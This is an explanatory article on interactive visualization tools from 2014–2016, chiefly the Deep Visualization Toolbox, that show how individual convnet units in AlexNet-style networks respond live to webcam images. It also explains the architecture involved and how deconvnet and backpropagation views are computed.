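# Interactive deep visualization toolboxes for watching convolutional network units respond live

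## What are the units of a convolutional network, and why look at them one by one?

Interactive deep visualization toolboxes are programs that show what happens inside an image-recognition network while it runs. The user holds an object up to a webcam, and the screen shows how strongly each part of the network responds, next to pictures that suggest what that part responds to in general. Researchers released several of these programs around 2015. The best known is the Deep Visualization Toolbox, which Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*.

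A convolutional network, or convnet, is a neural network that classifies an image by sliding learned filters across it, layer after layer. The parts shown on the screen are the network's units. Below, we walk through one network to show what a unit is, then explain why anyone would study one by itself.

### One image's path through AlexNet

The toolbox came with a near copy of AlexNet, the convnet that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. ImageNet is a collection of over 15 million labelled photographs in roughly 22,000 categories. An annual contest used 1,000 of those categories, with about 1.2 million training images. Entrants could submit five labels per image, and in 2012 a variant of AlexNet missed the right label for 15.3% of images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The 1,000 categories include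 Egyptian cats and computer keyboards but not faces, so a unit that responds to faces is notable, even though many of the photographs contain them.

An image enters the toolbox's network as a grid of 227 by 227 pixels, with three numbers (red, green, blue) for each pixel. The first layer, conv1, has 96 filters. A filter is a block of 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights. The network lays the block over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds up the products and adds a constant. The sum is large where the patch resembles the pattern in the weights. Then the filter moves four pixels along and the same sum starts again. That gives (227 − 11)/4 + 1 = 55 positions in each direction, so each filter turns the image into a 55 by 55 grid of numbers, and the 96 filters together produce 290,400 numbers. (Anyone who checks this against the 2012 paper will find a 224-pixel input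 and a count of 253,440; the 2017 reprint corrects the count.)

Next, the rectifier, max(0, *x*), sets every negative value to zero. Pooling then keeps only the largest value in each 3 by 3 window, with windows two steps apart, which shrinks a 55 by 55 grid to 27 by 27. AlexNet pools after conv1, conv2 and conv5. It also rescales values after the first two layers.

The second layer repeats the procedure on the output of the first. Its filters cover the conv1 grids instead of colours, so a conv2 filter responds to an arrangement of conv1 patterns, a conv3 filter responds to an arrangement of conv2 patterns, and so on through the later layers.

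| Layer | Filter width | Units | Grid per unit | Receptive field (pixels across) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 11 | 96 | 55 × 55 | 11 |
| conv2 | 5 | 256 | 27 × 27 | 51 |
| conv3 | 3 | 384 | 13 × 13 | 99 |
| conv4 | 3 | 384 | 13 × 13 | 131 |
| conv5 | 3 | 256 | 13 × 13 | 163 |
| fc6 | none | 4,096 | one number | whole image |
| fc7 | none | 4,096 | one number | whole image |
| fc8 | none | 1,000 | one number | whole image |

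After conv5, pooling leaves 256 grids of 6 by 6, or 9,216 numbers. The last three layers are fully connected, meaning each unit has a separate weight for every number in the layer below. These layers have no sliding filters, and their units are not arranged in a grid. The final layer, fc8, has one unit for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The softmax function turns its outputs *z* into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which are all positive and add up to one. The class with the highest probability is the network's answer.

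### What counts as one unit

Krizhevsky and colleagues count every position in every grid as a neuron, which gives a total of 650,000. People who inspect networks usually count differently. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) uses "filter", "channel", "neuron" and "unit" interchangeably for one whole channel of a convolutional layer, or for one neuron of a fully connected layer. By that count, AlexNet has 1,376 convolutional units and 9,192 fully connected ones. The number a unit outputs for a given input is its activation. A convolutional unit has one activation at each image position, and together these form its activation map.

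Treating the 169 positions of a conv5 map as one unit makes sense because the same weights produce all of them. The map has the same layout as the image, so a bright cell at the upper left means that the unit's pattern occurs at the upper left of the image. Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, measured the effect of discarding this layout. They reduced each pooled conv5 map to its largest value and trained a simple classifier on the result. The score for naming the objects in a photograph fell only from 65.6 to 62.5 out of 100, while the score for locating them fell from 47.6 to 25.4. One number per unit therefore keeps most of the information used for classification. On average, only about 27% of the pooled conv5 values are nonzero.

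The last column of the table gives the receptive field, the region of the input image that can affect one activation. A conv1 activation depends on 11 by 11 pixels. Pooling combines three neighbouring positions spaced four pixels apart, which widens the field to 11 + 2 × 4 = 19 pixels. After pooling, neighbouring positions are eight pixels apart, so a conv2 filter five positions wide covers 19 + 4 × 8 = 51 pixels. The same arithmetic gives 163 pixels for conv5 and 195 after the last pooling step, nearly the width of the image.

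Most of that area has little influence on the unit. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) took the images that activated a unit most strongly and covered each one with a small random patch, 11 pixels wide, at about 5,000 different places. A large change in activation meant that the covered part of the image mattered to the unit. Averaged over images, the region that mattered to a unit in the last pooling layer of an ImageNet network was about 70 pixels across, with wide variation between units. That is roughly a third of the picture's width, enough for a head or a wheel in a typical photograph.

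### Sixty million readable numbers

AlexNet has 60 million trained weights. More than half of them, 9,216 × 4,096 or about 38 million, connect the last pooling layer to fc6. Anyone with the model file can print every weight, and every activation for any image.

Before 2012 most vision researchers designed their systems by hand, and they could explain the parts because they had built them. In AlexNet a general procedure adjusts all the weights, a little at a time, to make the right labels more probable, but it doesn't explain what any weight is for. In the prologue to the 2017 reprint of the AlexNet paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that a leading conference had once rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and collaborators on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

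It is also hard to work out such an account afterwards. Pictures of conv1 filters are informative because the weights apply directly to pixels, and many of the filters look like edges or blobs of colour. From conv2 on, the weights apply to the outputs of other units, and pictures of them show nothing recognizable. The rectifier adds to the difficulty because a weight has no effect on an image for which the unit beneath it outputs zero. Yosinski and colleagues attribute the "black box" reputation of neural networks to their many interacting, non-linear parts. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, complained that without insight into why the models work, improving them comes down to trial and error.

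Lillicrap and Kording (2019) write in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, and that students understand those lines. After training, the researcher has a complete description of the network. Yet nobody Lillicrap and Kording know feels they grasp how the processing works.

Language models can now extract some information from raw weights, though so far only from very small networks. In one test in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), GPT-6 Astra received about 17,000 weights from networks that play simple games, with no tools and no way to run the networks. It reliably reconstructed the layout of the games but missed the mechanics, such as which action whacks a mole. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5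 read the weights of small convnets as plain text. When the researchers shuffled the class labels, the model still found a real split among the outputs, but it misnamed every pair of classes it tried to interpret. AlexNet has some 3,500 times as many weights as the game-playing networks. In practice, people study the inside of a convnet that size by looking at its activations.

### Whole layers or single units

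Yosinski and colleagues distinguish two ways of doing so. One is to study a layer as a whole. Aravindh Mahendran and Andrea Vedaldi, for example, searched for images that reproduce the activations of an entire layer to get an idea of how much of a picture survives to that depth. This approach makes sense because the units of a layer pass information upward together, and each one's contribution depends on the others.

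The other way is to interpret each unit separately, which is what the toolboxes are for. Neuroscientists have taken a similar approach for decades, recording from single cells to find out which sights excite them. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) points out that in an artificial network, an experimenter can examine every unit, using far more images than an animal could be shown.

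Looking at units had also helped improve a network's design. When Zeiler and Fergus visualized the first two layers of AlexNet, they saw conv1 filters for very fine and very coarse patterns with little in between, and conv2 patterns with artifacts from the four-pixel step. They cut the filters from 11 pixels to 7 and the step from four to two, and the network classified better. The example is modest because the fault was in the lowest layers, where pictures of filters are easiest to read.

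Yosinski and colleagues divide the single-unit methods by what they require. Dataset-centric methods require a trained network and a set of images to run through it. The simplest collects a unit's top images, the ones in the dataset that activate it most strongly. Another, Zeiler and Fergus's deconvnet method, sends a unit's activation backwards through the network to highlight the part of an image responsible for that activation. Network-centric methods require only the network. In 2009, Dumitru Erhan and colleagues showed how to start from an arbitrary image and alter it step by step to increase one unit's activation. This produces an optimized image, a synthetic picture that strongly activates the unit.

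Each kind has a weakness. Top images are real photographs, but they cover only the extreme end of a unit's behaviour. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a unit whose ten top images are all cats, which doesn't show how the unit responds to other cats. Optimized images do not depend on what a dataset contains, but without some restraint the procedure drifts towards extreme pixel values and fine repeating patterns unlike anything in nature. A webcam supplies images, as a dataset does, but the user chooses them on the spot and can change them to test a guess.

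### Does a single unit mean anything?

All single-unit methods assume that individual units represent something identifiable, which was still in dispute in 2014. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, distinguished local representations, in which each thing has its own unit, from distributed ones, in which each thing is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit helps represent many things. They favoured distributed representations partly because they help a network generalize. If chimpanzees and gorillas have similar patterns, a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions will automatically raise its estimate that gorillas do too. They also warned that a local scheme makes a network easy to label, but that the resulting sense of understanding is often an illusion when the network's behaviour depends on the whole pattern.

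*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) tested whether individual units in convnets are special. A layer's activations for image *x* form a list of numbers, φ(*x*). The activation of unit *i* is one entry in that list, $\langle \phi(x), e_i \rangle$, where $e_i$ has a one in place *i* and zeros elsewhere. One can also choose a random direction *v*, which is a random weighted mixture of all the units, and compute $\langle \phi(x), v \rangle$. If units are special, the images that activate a unit most strongly should have more in common than the images that score highest on a random mixture.

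Szegedy and colleagues first tried this on a convnet for handwritten digits. The top images for one unit shared a round lower stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. They repeated the comparison on AlexNet with ImageNet photographs, and again the groups of images for both units and random directions looked meaningful. They concluded that "the space, rather than the individual units" holds the semantic information in the high layers.

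The evidence was weaker than the conclusion required. The published comparison shows only the top images, in rows that readers judge by eye, with no score for how coherent each row is. Agrawal and colleagues used a stricter test, in which a cat unit has to respond strongly to all cats and to nothing else, and got mixed results. A few conv5 units roughly passed, for classes such as bicycles, people, cars and cats, but most classes needed 30 to 40 units together.

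Li and colleagues, who still called the debate open in late 2015, describe a middle position between local and fully distributed codes. In a slightly distributed code, a handful of units together represent a feature, while in a fully distributed one, the units are interchangeable axes of a large space. The distinction matters for a tool that gives every unit its own window. If conv5 is fully distributed, its 256 windows show 256 arbitrary directions in the layer's space, and random mixtures of units would be just as informative. The rival hypothesis is that training produces a special set of axes, in which single units correspond to things people can name. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) tested this directly by comparing AlexNet's own units with random rotations of them.

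## Which tools let people watch units respond in 2014 and 2015?

Interactive displays of a convnet's insides are older than AlexNet. LeNet, the digit-reading convnet that Yann LeCun and colleagues described in 1998, came with a display of its predictions and the features it extracted from an image. In *deepViz*, Bruckner, Rosen and Sparks call this a compelling demonstration because viewers could see the network handle moved or distorted digits, but they say it did not help people design networks.

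After AlexNet, several groups wrote display programs for larger networks. These programs differ in whether they take images from a live camera or a stored collection, whether they show single units or only the predicted classes, which pictures they use to explain a unit, and who could run them.

### Stored images and training snapshots

deepViz came out of the University of California, Berkeley, some time between December 2013 and May 2014. (The paper bears no date, but it cites a web page as of 11 December 2013, and a report from the following May builds on the system.) Its purpose was to help people find faults in their networks. Building a convnet meant choosing the number of layers, the width of the filters and many other settings, largely by trial and error. Bruckner and colleagues remarked that most people with a feel for these choices now worked at Google or Facebook.

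To use deepViz, the user first trains a network with a modified version of cuda-convnet, Krizhevsky's training program, which saves complete snapshots of the network at several points during training. deepViz then runs as a local web page. Clicking a layer in a diagram shows its filters as small images. Searching for "plane" finds photographs of aeroplanes, and clicking one runs it through the saved network and displays the selected layer's output. A slider steps through the snapshots, so the user can watch edge filters emerge in the first layer.

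deepViz displayed the activations of single units but did not show what a unit responds to in general. Bruckner and colleagues planned to show a filter's top images whenever the mouse passed over it, and to add something like Zeiler and Fergus's deconvnet method later. The photographs came from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 images, each only 32 pixels wide, in ten classes. To run the program, a user needed those images, the snapshots and a precomputed database of statistics, though the *DeepViz* code repository offered sample files for people who wanted to start quickly.

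*ML-o-scope* (Bruckner, 2014), a report published on 16 May, extended the system to networks trained on ImageNet. The tool kept the slider and the stored images, and it could read networks from three training programs, each through an adaptor of fewer than 100 lines of code.

In a small CIFAR-10 network, ML-o-scope's picture of the fully connected layer stayed the same from one snapshot to the next. Bruckner suspected a bug, checked the files, and found that the weights had hardly changed during training. A second network, with a fixed random matrix in place of that layer, had fewer than 6% as many trained weights but reached about the same error, 25 to 26% after ten passes through the data. The result does not carry over to AlexNet, whose fully connected layers learn a great deal. It came from watching a whole layer's weights over time, so it is weak evidence for the value of looking at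 one unit. Bruckner also designed a study in which 20 users would tune networks with and without ML-o-scope, but reported no results from it.

### A camera in front of the network

Other programs handled live video but showed only the network's answer. The repository for OverFeat, New York University's entry in the 2013 ImageNet contest, dates from 24 January 2014, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Michael Mathieu, Pierre Sermanet and Yann LeCun packaged OverFeat with a webcam program that displays the most likely classes and their probabilities. Users could also get the output of any layer, but as a long list of numbers for other software to read.

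Yosinski and Lipson demonstrated *Playing with Convnets* at the NIPS machine-learning conference in December 2014. Visitors stood in front of a video camera connected to a trained convnet and saw, in real time, the activations they caused throughout the network and its classification decisions. In announcing the demonstration, Yosinski and Lipson complained that the inner workings of convnets usually stay hidden behind error scores, and wrote that they had found the live view "surprisingly fun and informative".

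A visitor who suspected that a unit responded to round things could test this by holding up a plate, tilting it, and covering half of it with a hand. A deepViz user could do this only if the collection contained suitable pictures. However, Yosinski and Lipson don't describe any pictures that explained the units, so visitors had to work out what each unit responded to from its activity alone.

A few weeks later, on 4 January 2015, Parag Mital published a similar downloadable program. *Real-Time Object Recognition with ofxCaffe* (Mital, 2015) describes connecting several convnets to the webcam of a 2014 MacBook Pro. CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, processed about 18 frames a second, and GoogLeNet processed about 24. The 16-layer and 19-layer VGG networks were slower, at about 7 and 5.

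These rates made live inspection feasible outside a laboratory. A program has to respond within about 0.1 seconds for its feedback to seem continuous, according to perception research cited in Harley's *An Interactive Node-Link Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015). At 18 frames a second, CaffeNet took about 0.056 seconds per frame, well within that limit. The VGG networks took between 0.14 and 0.2 seconds, which is usable but visibly jerky. Mital also ran CaffeNet over a grid of positions in each frame to locate an object. An 8 by 8 grid ran at about 12 frames a second, but a 34 by 17 grid ran at only about one.

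ofxCaffe gave a rudimentary view of single units. The user could step through the layers, but Mital's screenshots show only the first three channels of any deeper layer, or three of the 256 in conv5. Mital wanted to add Zeiler and Fergus's deconvnet method but had not yet worked out how.

Mital therefore learned mostly from the class labels, and the results were discouraging. The networks did well with one unobstructed object against a plain background but were "horrible" in everyday scenes, where the label often jumped between categories although nothing had moved. Shown a hand, the network gave a probability above 0.5 to "band-aid". It labeled Mital's face as ski goggles or sunglasses. Mital found these guesses poor but understandable given the training data. They also show the limits of displaying only predictions. "Band-aid" is the nearest available label for something on skin, and a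 user can't tell from it whether any unit inside the network responded to the hand itself.

### What Caffe and shared weights contributed

Both ofxCaffe and the Deep Visualization Toolbox rely on Caffe, a program for training and running convnets that Yangqing Jia and others developed at Berkeley. Caffe keeps a network in two files, a text description of the layers and a much larger file of trained weights. Anyone with both files can run the network without training it. Bruckner put the training time for an ImageNet network at a few days, even on a machine with a recent graphics processor. Running a trained network takes so much less computation that an ordinary processor is enough.

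Researchers began to publish their weights in this form, and a public collection, the Caffe Model Zoo, made them easy to find. This let Mital try six different networks on one laptop during a holiday. Some shared networks had been trained for other tasks. MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, CSAIL, offered convnets trained on Places, its collection of about 2.5 million photographs in 205 scene categories.

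Shared weights also let readers check claims about single units. The numbering of units in a layer is arbitrary, so if two people train AlexNet separately, unit 151 of conv5 in one network has no particular relation to unit 151 in the other. Yosinski and colleagues reported that unit 151 in their network responds to faces, and any reader could download the weights and test the claim on the same unit with a webcam.

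### The release of the Deep Visualization Toolbox

Ecosyste.ms' *DeepVis Toolbox* lists 25 April 2015 as the creation date of the toolbox's code repository. The repository may not have been public then, but the toolbox's instructions also mention an April 2015 version. Yosinski and colleagues submitted the accompanying paper on 22 June and presented it in July at the Deep Learning Workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Lille. Nuit Blanche's blog post *#ICML2015 codes* (2015) shared links to the code and a video on 10 July. A revised version followed in February 2016.

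The toolbox keeps the main features of the NIPS demonstration and adds images that help explain the selected unit. It takes images from a webcam or from files and displays every layer. Next to the selected unit, it shows optimized images, top images and deconvnet views of those top images. Yosinski and colleagues considered stored images useful for slow, detailed study and live video useful for seeing how the responses change. They intended the toolbox for experts looking for ways to improve a network and for the many newcomers who were applying ready-made software without much sense of why it worked.

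New users still had to compile a modified version of Caffe, because the standard one lacked the deconvnet method, and download a 230-megabyte file of weights and 1.1 gigabytes of pictures. The instructions cover Mac and Linux. For anyone who couldn't get it to work on either, they suggest a container made by another user, John Moeller, or a rented Amazon server, though on the server the display is much slower and the webcam doesn't work.

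The pictures made a larger difference to who got the full benefit. They take far too long to compute live. Searching 1.3 million training images for the nine that most activated each unit took 40 hours, so Yosinski and colleagues did it once, for the network they supplied, and saved the results. People who loaded their own network could watch its activations almost at once, but the explanatory panels stayed empty until they computed the pictures themselves. The February 2016 revision made it easier to load other networks. It moved each user's settings into a separate file, and a ready-made template for a network such as GoogLeNet could fill in the right panel sizes, but the revision still did not include pictures for those networks.

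### Tools without a camera

Other tools of the period explained networks without using a camera. MIT's DrawNet, which MIT CSAIL lists without a date as DrawCNN, displays units together with the connections between them. A set of lecture slides, *What's going on inside deep networks?*, shows it with layers running from conv1 to the last pooling layer. A live activation display leaves out the connections between units, so a webcam user can see that a conv5 unit responds to a face, but not which conv4 units it draws on. DrawNet shows these connections for a trained network in general, but not how the network handles a particular image.

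*mNeuron*, by Wei, Zhou and colleagues, is a plugin for Matlab, a commercial program for numerical computing, that makes optimized images for single units. It reads networks from Caffe and from MatConvNet, a Matlab equivalent, so researchers could use it on their own networks. In one demonstration, Wei, Zhou and colleagues took image patches of a dog, a fire, a clock and a wheel, found the units that each patch activated most strongly in four networks, and made optimized images for those units. This lets users compare architectures, which is hard to do by showing objects to one network.

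The plugin's page has no date either, but in July 2015 the same four researchers published a related paper, *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN* (Wei, Zhou and colleagues, 2015), which gives a reason to distrust the colours in synthetic images. They produced pictures with wildly different colour schemes whose activations after the last pooling layer differed by less than 1% from those of the original photograph. If such changes barely affect the activations, the optimization does little to favour natural colours. They also argued that the different looks of one class, such as the various ways an orange can appear in a photograph, depend on groups of units. mNeuron can therefore make an image that raises the total activation of a group, while the toolbox's panels handle only one unit at a time.

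Harley's 2015 program is live but needs no camera. The user draws a digit in a web browser, and every activation in a small convnet changes with the drawing. Hovering over a unit reveals its connections to the layer below, and clicking it shows the filter, the part of the image it covers and the calculation. If the user slowly turns a 1 into a 2, the output for "1" fades while the output for "2" grows. Harley wrote it for students, who had nothing to install and could run it on a phone. The trade-off is a small network, which has six filters in its first layer and 16 in its second, and recognizes only the ten digits. Harley measured the program's response time but, like Bruckner, left a proper test of its benefit to users for later.

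### The tools compared

| Tool | Date | Images | What it displays | Pictures explaining a unit | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepViz | between December 2013 and May 2014 | stored (CIFAR-10) | filters and activations during training | none (top images planned) | people with training snapshots, or the sample files |
| OverFeat webcam program | January 2014 | live camera | class predictions | none | anyone, with downloaded weights |
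| ML-o-scope | May 2014 | stored (CIFAR-10, ImageNet) | filters and activations during training | none beyond the filters | people with training snapshots |
| *Playing with Convnets* | December 2014 | live camera | activations and class predictions | none described | conference visitors |
| ofxCaffe | January 2015 | live camera | class predictions and a few channels per layer | none (deconvnet view planned) | Caffe users, with shared weights |
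| Deep Visualization Toolbox | April 2015, revised February 2016 | live camera or stored | every unit in every layer | optimized images, top images, deconvnet views | Caffe users; pictures supplied for one network |
| DrawNet | undated | no live input | units and their connections | not specified | listed publicly by MIT |
| mNeuron | undated; related paper July 2015 | no live input | single units or groups of units | optimized images | Matlab users, with their own or shared networks |
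| Harley's program | 2015 | live drawing | every activation in a small convnet | filter, image patch and calculation | anyone with a suitable web browser |

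## What does the Deep Visualization Toolbox show, and how is each view computed?

The Deep Visualization Toolbox runs in one window with seven main panes. Four show how the network responds to the current camera image, and the other three show stored pictures.

### The seven panes

When the user points the camera at a parked car and opens conv5, the first pane shows the camera image and the second shows the activation maps of all 256 conv5 units as small greyscale tiles. The user then selects one tile, perhaps for a unit that responds to car wheels, like the one in the toolbox's instructions (reproduced by Ecosyste.ms).

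A third pane enlarges the selected unit's 13 by 13 map. If the map's lower corners are bright, the user can check whether the wheels are in the same corners of the image. Below the enlarged map, the backward view traces the response to individual pixels.

The right side of the window shows nine optimized images, nine top images, and deconvnet views of those nine top images. A single picture would hide the variety of patterns that strongly activate a unit. Zeiler and Fergus had already switched from showing the strongest activation to showing the nine strongest for this reason.

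| Pane | Changes when the scene changes | Changes when the user selects another unit | Live or stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera image | yes | no | live |
| All maps of the layer | yes | no | live |
| Selected unit, enlarged | yes | yes | live |
| Backward view | yes | yes | live |
| Nine optimized images | no | yes | stored |
| Nine top images | no | yes | stored |
| Deconvnet views of the top images | no | yes | stored |

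The stored pictures give the user a first guess about what a unit detects, and the live panes let the user test it. Either view can correct a mistaken impression from the other. Yosinski and colleagues describe a conv5 unit that also responded to flowers on a blanket, although its top nine images all show dog faces. Someone who saw only those images and their deconvnet views would have missed the response to flowers.

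A status line shows the current settings. In a screenshot reproduced in Selvaraju's Georgia Tech lecture slides, *CS 4803 / 7643*, it shows unit 26 of conv5 as the selected unit, deconvnet as the backward method, and a speed of 0.8 frames a second. At that speed, a user who moves an object waits more than a second to see the effect. The toolbox can run on a CPU or a GPU, so its response time can differ considerably between machines.

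### How a whole layer fits on a screen

Yosinski and colleagues draw each conv5 map as a 13 × 13 pixel image, with one pixel per activation. They arrange the 256 maps row by row in a 16 × 16 grid, so the whole layer takes up 208 × 208 pixels, not counting the gaps between tiles.

The first layer has the most activations. Its 96 maps don't fill a square, so they go into a 10 by 10 grid with four empty cells. Each map is 55 pixels across, which gives 550 pixels a side. Caffe's *filter visualization*, an example notebook for the same type of network, also arranges maps in a square grid. The same rule gives these sizes for the other layers:

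| Layer | Maps | Grid | Pixels per side, without gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 of 55 × 55 | 10 × 10 | 550 |
| conv2 | 256 of 27 × 27 | 16 × 16 | 432 |
| conv3 and conv4 | 384 of 13 × 13 | 20 × 20 | 260 |
| conv5 | 256 of 13 × 13 | 16 × 16 | 208 |
| fc6 and fc7 | 4,096 single values | 64 × 64 | 64 |
| fc8 | 1,000 single values | 32 × 32 | 32 |

The layers get smaller because pooling shrinks the maps faster than the number of units grows. Between conv1 and conv2, for example, the number of units rises by a factor of 2.7, but each map shrinks to about a quarter of its area, so the total falls from 290,400 activations to 186,624. By conv5 it is 43,264. Conv1, the largest layer, takes up only part of a laptop screen, so the toolbox can show any layer complete, including the pooling and normalization layers.

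Showing the complete layer matters because this network has a single path from input to output, so everything that affects the classification has to pass through each layer in turn. Yosinski and colleagues stress that nothing happens out of sight, but their argument depends on the architecture. GoogLeNet, which the toolbox can also load, splits into parallel branches, and a layer on one branch carries only some of the information. The size limit also depends on the architecture. With Zeiler and Fergus's two-pixel step, the first layer's maps are about 110 pixels wide, and 96 of them need a square about 1,100 pixels wide. The toolbox has a setting that scales down the whole window.

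The order of the tiles in the grid is arbitrary, so two bright tiles side by side need not have anything in common. In the fully connected layers, each tile is a single value, and the grid layout only saves space.

### Sending an activation back to the pixels

The enlarged map shows roughly where a unit responds. The backward view is meant to show which pixels cause the response. The toolbox can compute this view by backpropagation or by Zeiler and Fergus's deconvnet method.

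Backpropagation is the standard procedure for training neural networks. It works from the top layer down, calculating how much a small change in each number would change a chosen output. During training, that output is the network's error, and the results determine how to adjust the weights. The toolbox instead uses one unit's activation as the output and continues the calculation down to the pixels.

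Deconvnet has a different motivation. Zeiler and Fergus wanted to reconstruct, layer by layer, the activity that gave rise to an activation. For a conv5 unit, the procedure goes as follows:

1. Run the image forward through the network. In every pooling window, record which position held the largest value. Zeiler and Fergus call these records switches.
2. Keep the activation under study and set all the others in conv5 to zero.
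3. Set any negative values to zero, then use the conv5 filters in reverse to carry the signal down to conv4.
4. Repeat step 3 for conv4 and conv3.
5. Undo the pooling between conv2 and conv3 with the switches, then repeat step 3 for conv2.
6. Undo the pooling between conv1 and conv2, repeat step 3 for conv1, and display the result as an image.

Using a filter in reverse means spreading a value over the positions it came from, in proportion to the weights. For example, if a filter has three weights, (2, −1, 3), and a signal of 5 arrives from the layer above, the three positions under the filter receive 10, −5 and 15. The program spreads the next signal the same way, one step over, and adds the contributions where they overlap. In practice, it gets the same result by sliding the filter, flipped vertically and horizontally, across the upper map. This step needs no information about the image.

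Pooling is harder to reverse because it discards values. Suppose a row of five activations is (2, 1, 6, 3, 4). With windows of three, two steps apart, the first window contains 2, 1 and 6 and the second contains 6, 3 and 4. Both output their maximum, 6, which doesn't show the other four values or where the 6 was. The switches record its position, the third in the row. If signals of 5 and 2 come back for the two windows, they add up at the third position, which gives (0, 0, 7, 0, 0). Zeiler and Fergus call this an approximate inverse because it doesn't recover the discarded values.

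Because of the switches, a deconvnet view is specific to one image and doesn't show everything the unit responds to. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) trained a network without pooling layers, so there were no switches to record. Deconvnet still produced clear patterns for the lowest layers, but no sharp, recognizable structure for the higher ones. They attribute this to the wider range of images that can strongly activate a higher unit, which leaves no single pattern to reconstruct unless a particular image supplies the details.

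Deconvnet skips AlexNet's normalization layers, passing the signal through them unchanged. Mahendran and Vedaldi found in *Salient deconvolutional networks* that this makes little difference to the picture.

### Backpropagation and deconvnet at a rectifier

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, compared the two methods layer by layer. They found that both treat filters and pooling in the same way and differ only at the rectifier, the function max(0, *x*) that follows each convolution.

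Let $X_n$ be the values that enter a rectifier on the way up and $X_{n+1}$ the values that leave it, and let *f* be the activation under study. The symbol $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals one where the condition in brackets holds and zero elsewhere. Backpropagation calculates

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial X_n} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial X_{n+1}}\,\mathbf{1}(X_n > 0),$$

while deconvnet, whose backward signal is *R*, calculates

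$$R_n = R_{n+1}\,\mathbf{1}(R_{n+1} > 0).$$

In other words, backpropagation blocks a signal where the forward value was negative, and deconvnet blocks a signal that is itself negative. Here is an example with three values:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward value entering the rectifier | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Forward value leaving it | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Backward signal arriving from above | −0.5 | 4 | 1 |
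| Backpropagation passes down | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Deconvnet passes down | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The backpropagation results are slopes. If the first value rose from 2 to 2.1, the selected unit's activation would fall by 0.05. If the second rose from −1 to −0.9, the activation would stay the same, because the rectifier outputs zero in both cases. If the third rose from 3 to 3.1, the activation would rise by 0.1.

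These predictions are reliable only for small changes. If the second value rose to 1, the rectifier would start to let it through, and the activation might go up by about 4, even though the slope at the current value is zero. For the same reason, a backpropagation view doesn't show how much of the activation each pixel accounts for, or what would happen if the user covered the wheel. Simonyan and colleagues make a narrower claim, that large slopes mark the pixels where the smallest change would have the largest effect.

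The deconvnet results are harder to interpret. The second value was negative, so the rectifier output zero and contributed nothing to the selected unit for this image, yet deconvnet passes down a signal of 4. It also drops the −0.5, although that connection lowered the activation. Zeiler and Fergus justify the rule by arguing that activations are never negative after a rectifier, so a reconstruction of them shouldn't be negative either. That makes sense for a reconstruction, but, as Springenberg and colleagues note, deconvnet does not compute a true gradient.

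Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, say that deconvnet picks out the pixels that had a beneficial effect on the unit. This is only roughly true, since the largest signal in the example belongs to a value that had no effect. In AlexNet, this problem arises mainly at conv3 and conv4. After conv1 and conv2, the switches send each signal to the largest value in a window, which is positive unless the whole window is zero. No pooling follows conv3 or conv4, so signals reach both active and inactive positions.

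A third rule, which Springenberg and colleagues call guided backpropagation, applies both tests and passes down (0, 0, 1) in the example. It gives sharper pictures than the other two. Grün and colleagues' Matlab library includes all three rules, but the Deep Visualization Toolbox's instructions mention only backpropagation and deconvnet.

### Reading the backward view

The choice of rule visibly changes the display. In Mahendran and Vedaldi's comparisons, backpropagation gives a fuzzy patch in about the right place, while deconvnet reproduces edges and outlines but spreads over more of the image.

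Mahendran and Vedaldi say that only backpropagation can be interpreted directly, as a slope. They found that the images produced by reversing the network depend more on the switches and rectifier settings than on which unit the user selects. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* similarly describes deconvnet as partially recovering the input image. A wheel may therefore look sharp in the backward view because it was sharp in the camera image, rather than because of the selected unit.

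Zeiler and Fergus checked their pictures against the network's behaviour by sliding a grey square across three photographs and recording the total activation of one unit in the fifth layer. The activation dropped sharply when the square covered the region that appeared in the deconvnet view. This supports using the view to locate what a unit responds to, though three photographs are a small sample.

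The same test showed that a strong response may matter little to the classification. In one photograph, the most active unit responded to text on a car, but the probability of the correct class depended most on the wheel. In another, the most active unit responded to people's faces, while the classifier was sensitive to the dog. Neither the enlarged map nor a backward view from the selected unit shows how much that unit contributed to the classification. The user would have to start the backward pass from a class unit in the last layer to see that.

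### How the top images were found

A convolutional unit has many activations for each image, so the search for its top images ranks them by the unit's highest activation. That activation depends on only part of the image, so the toolbox shows just that patch, which is at most 163 pixels across in conv5.

The deconvnet views beside the top images help when the patches seem unrelated. Zeiler and Fergus describe a fifth-layer unit whose nine patches appear to have little in common. The deconvnet views show the grass in the background, not the objects in the foreground. Someone who saw only the patches would probably have tried to explain the unit by the objects.

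Yosinski and colleagues' search processed 1.3 million images in 40 hours, or roughly nine images a second. One forward pass produces the activations of every unit, so a single search can cover all of them. Searching for just one unit when the user selects it would take almost as long, because the program would still have to run every image through the network.
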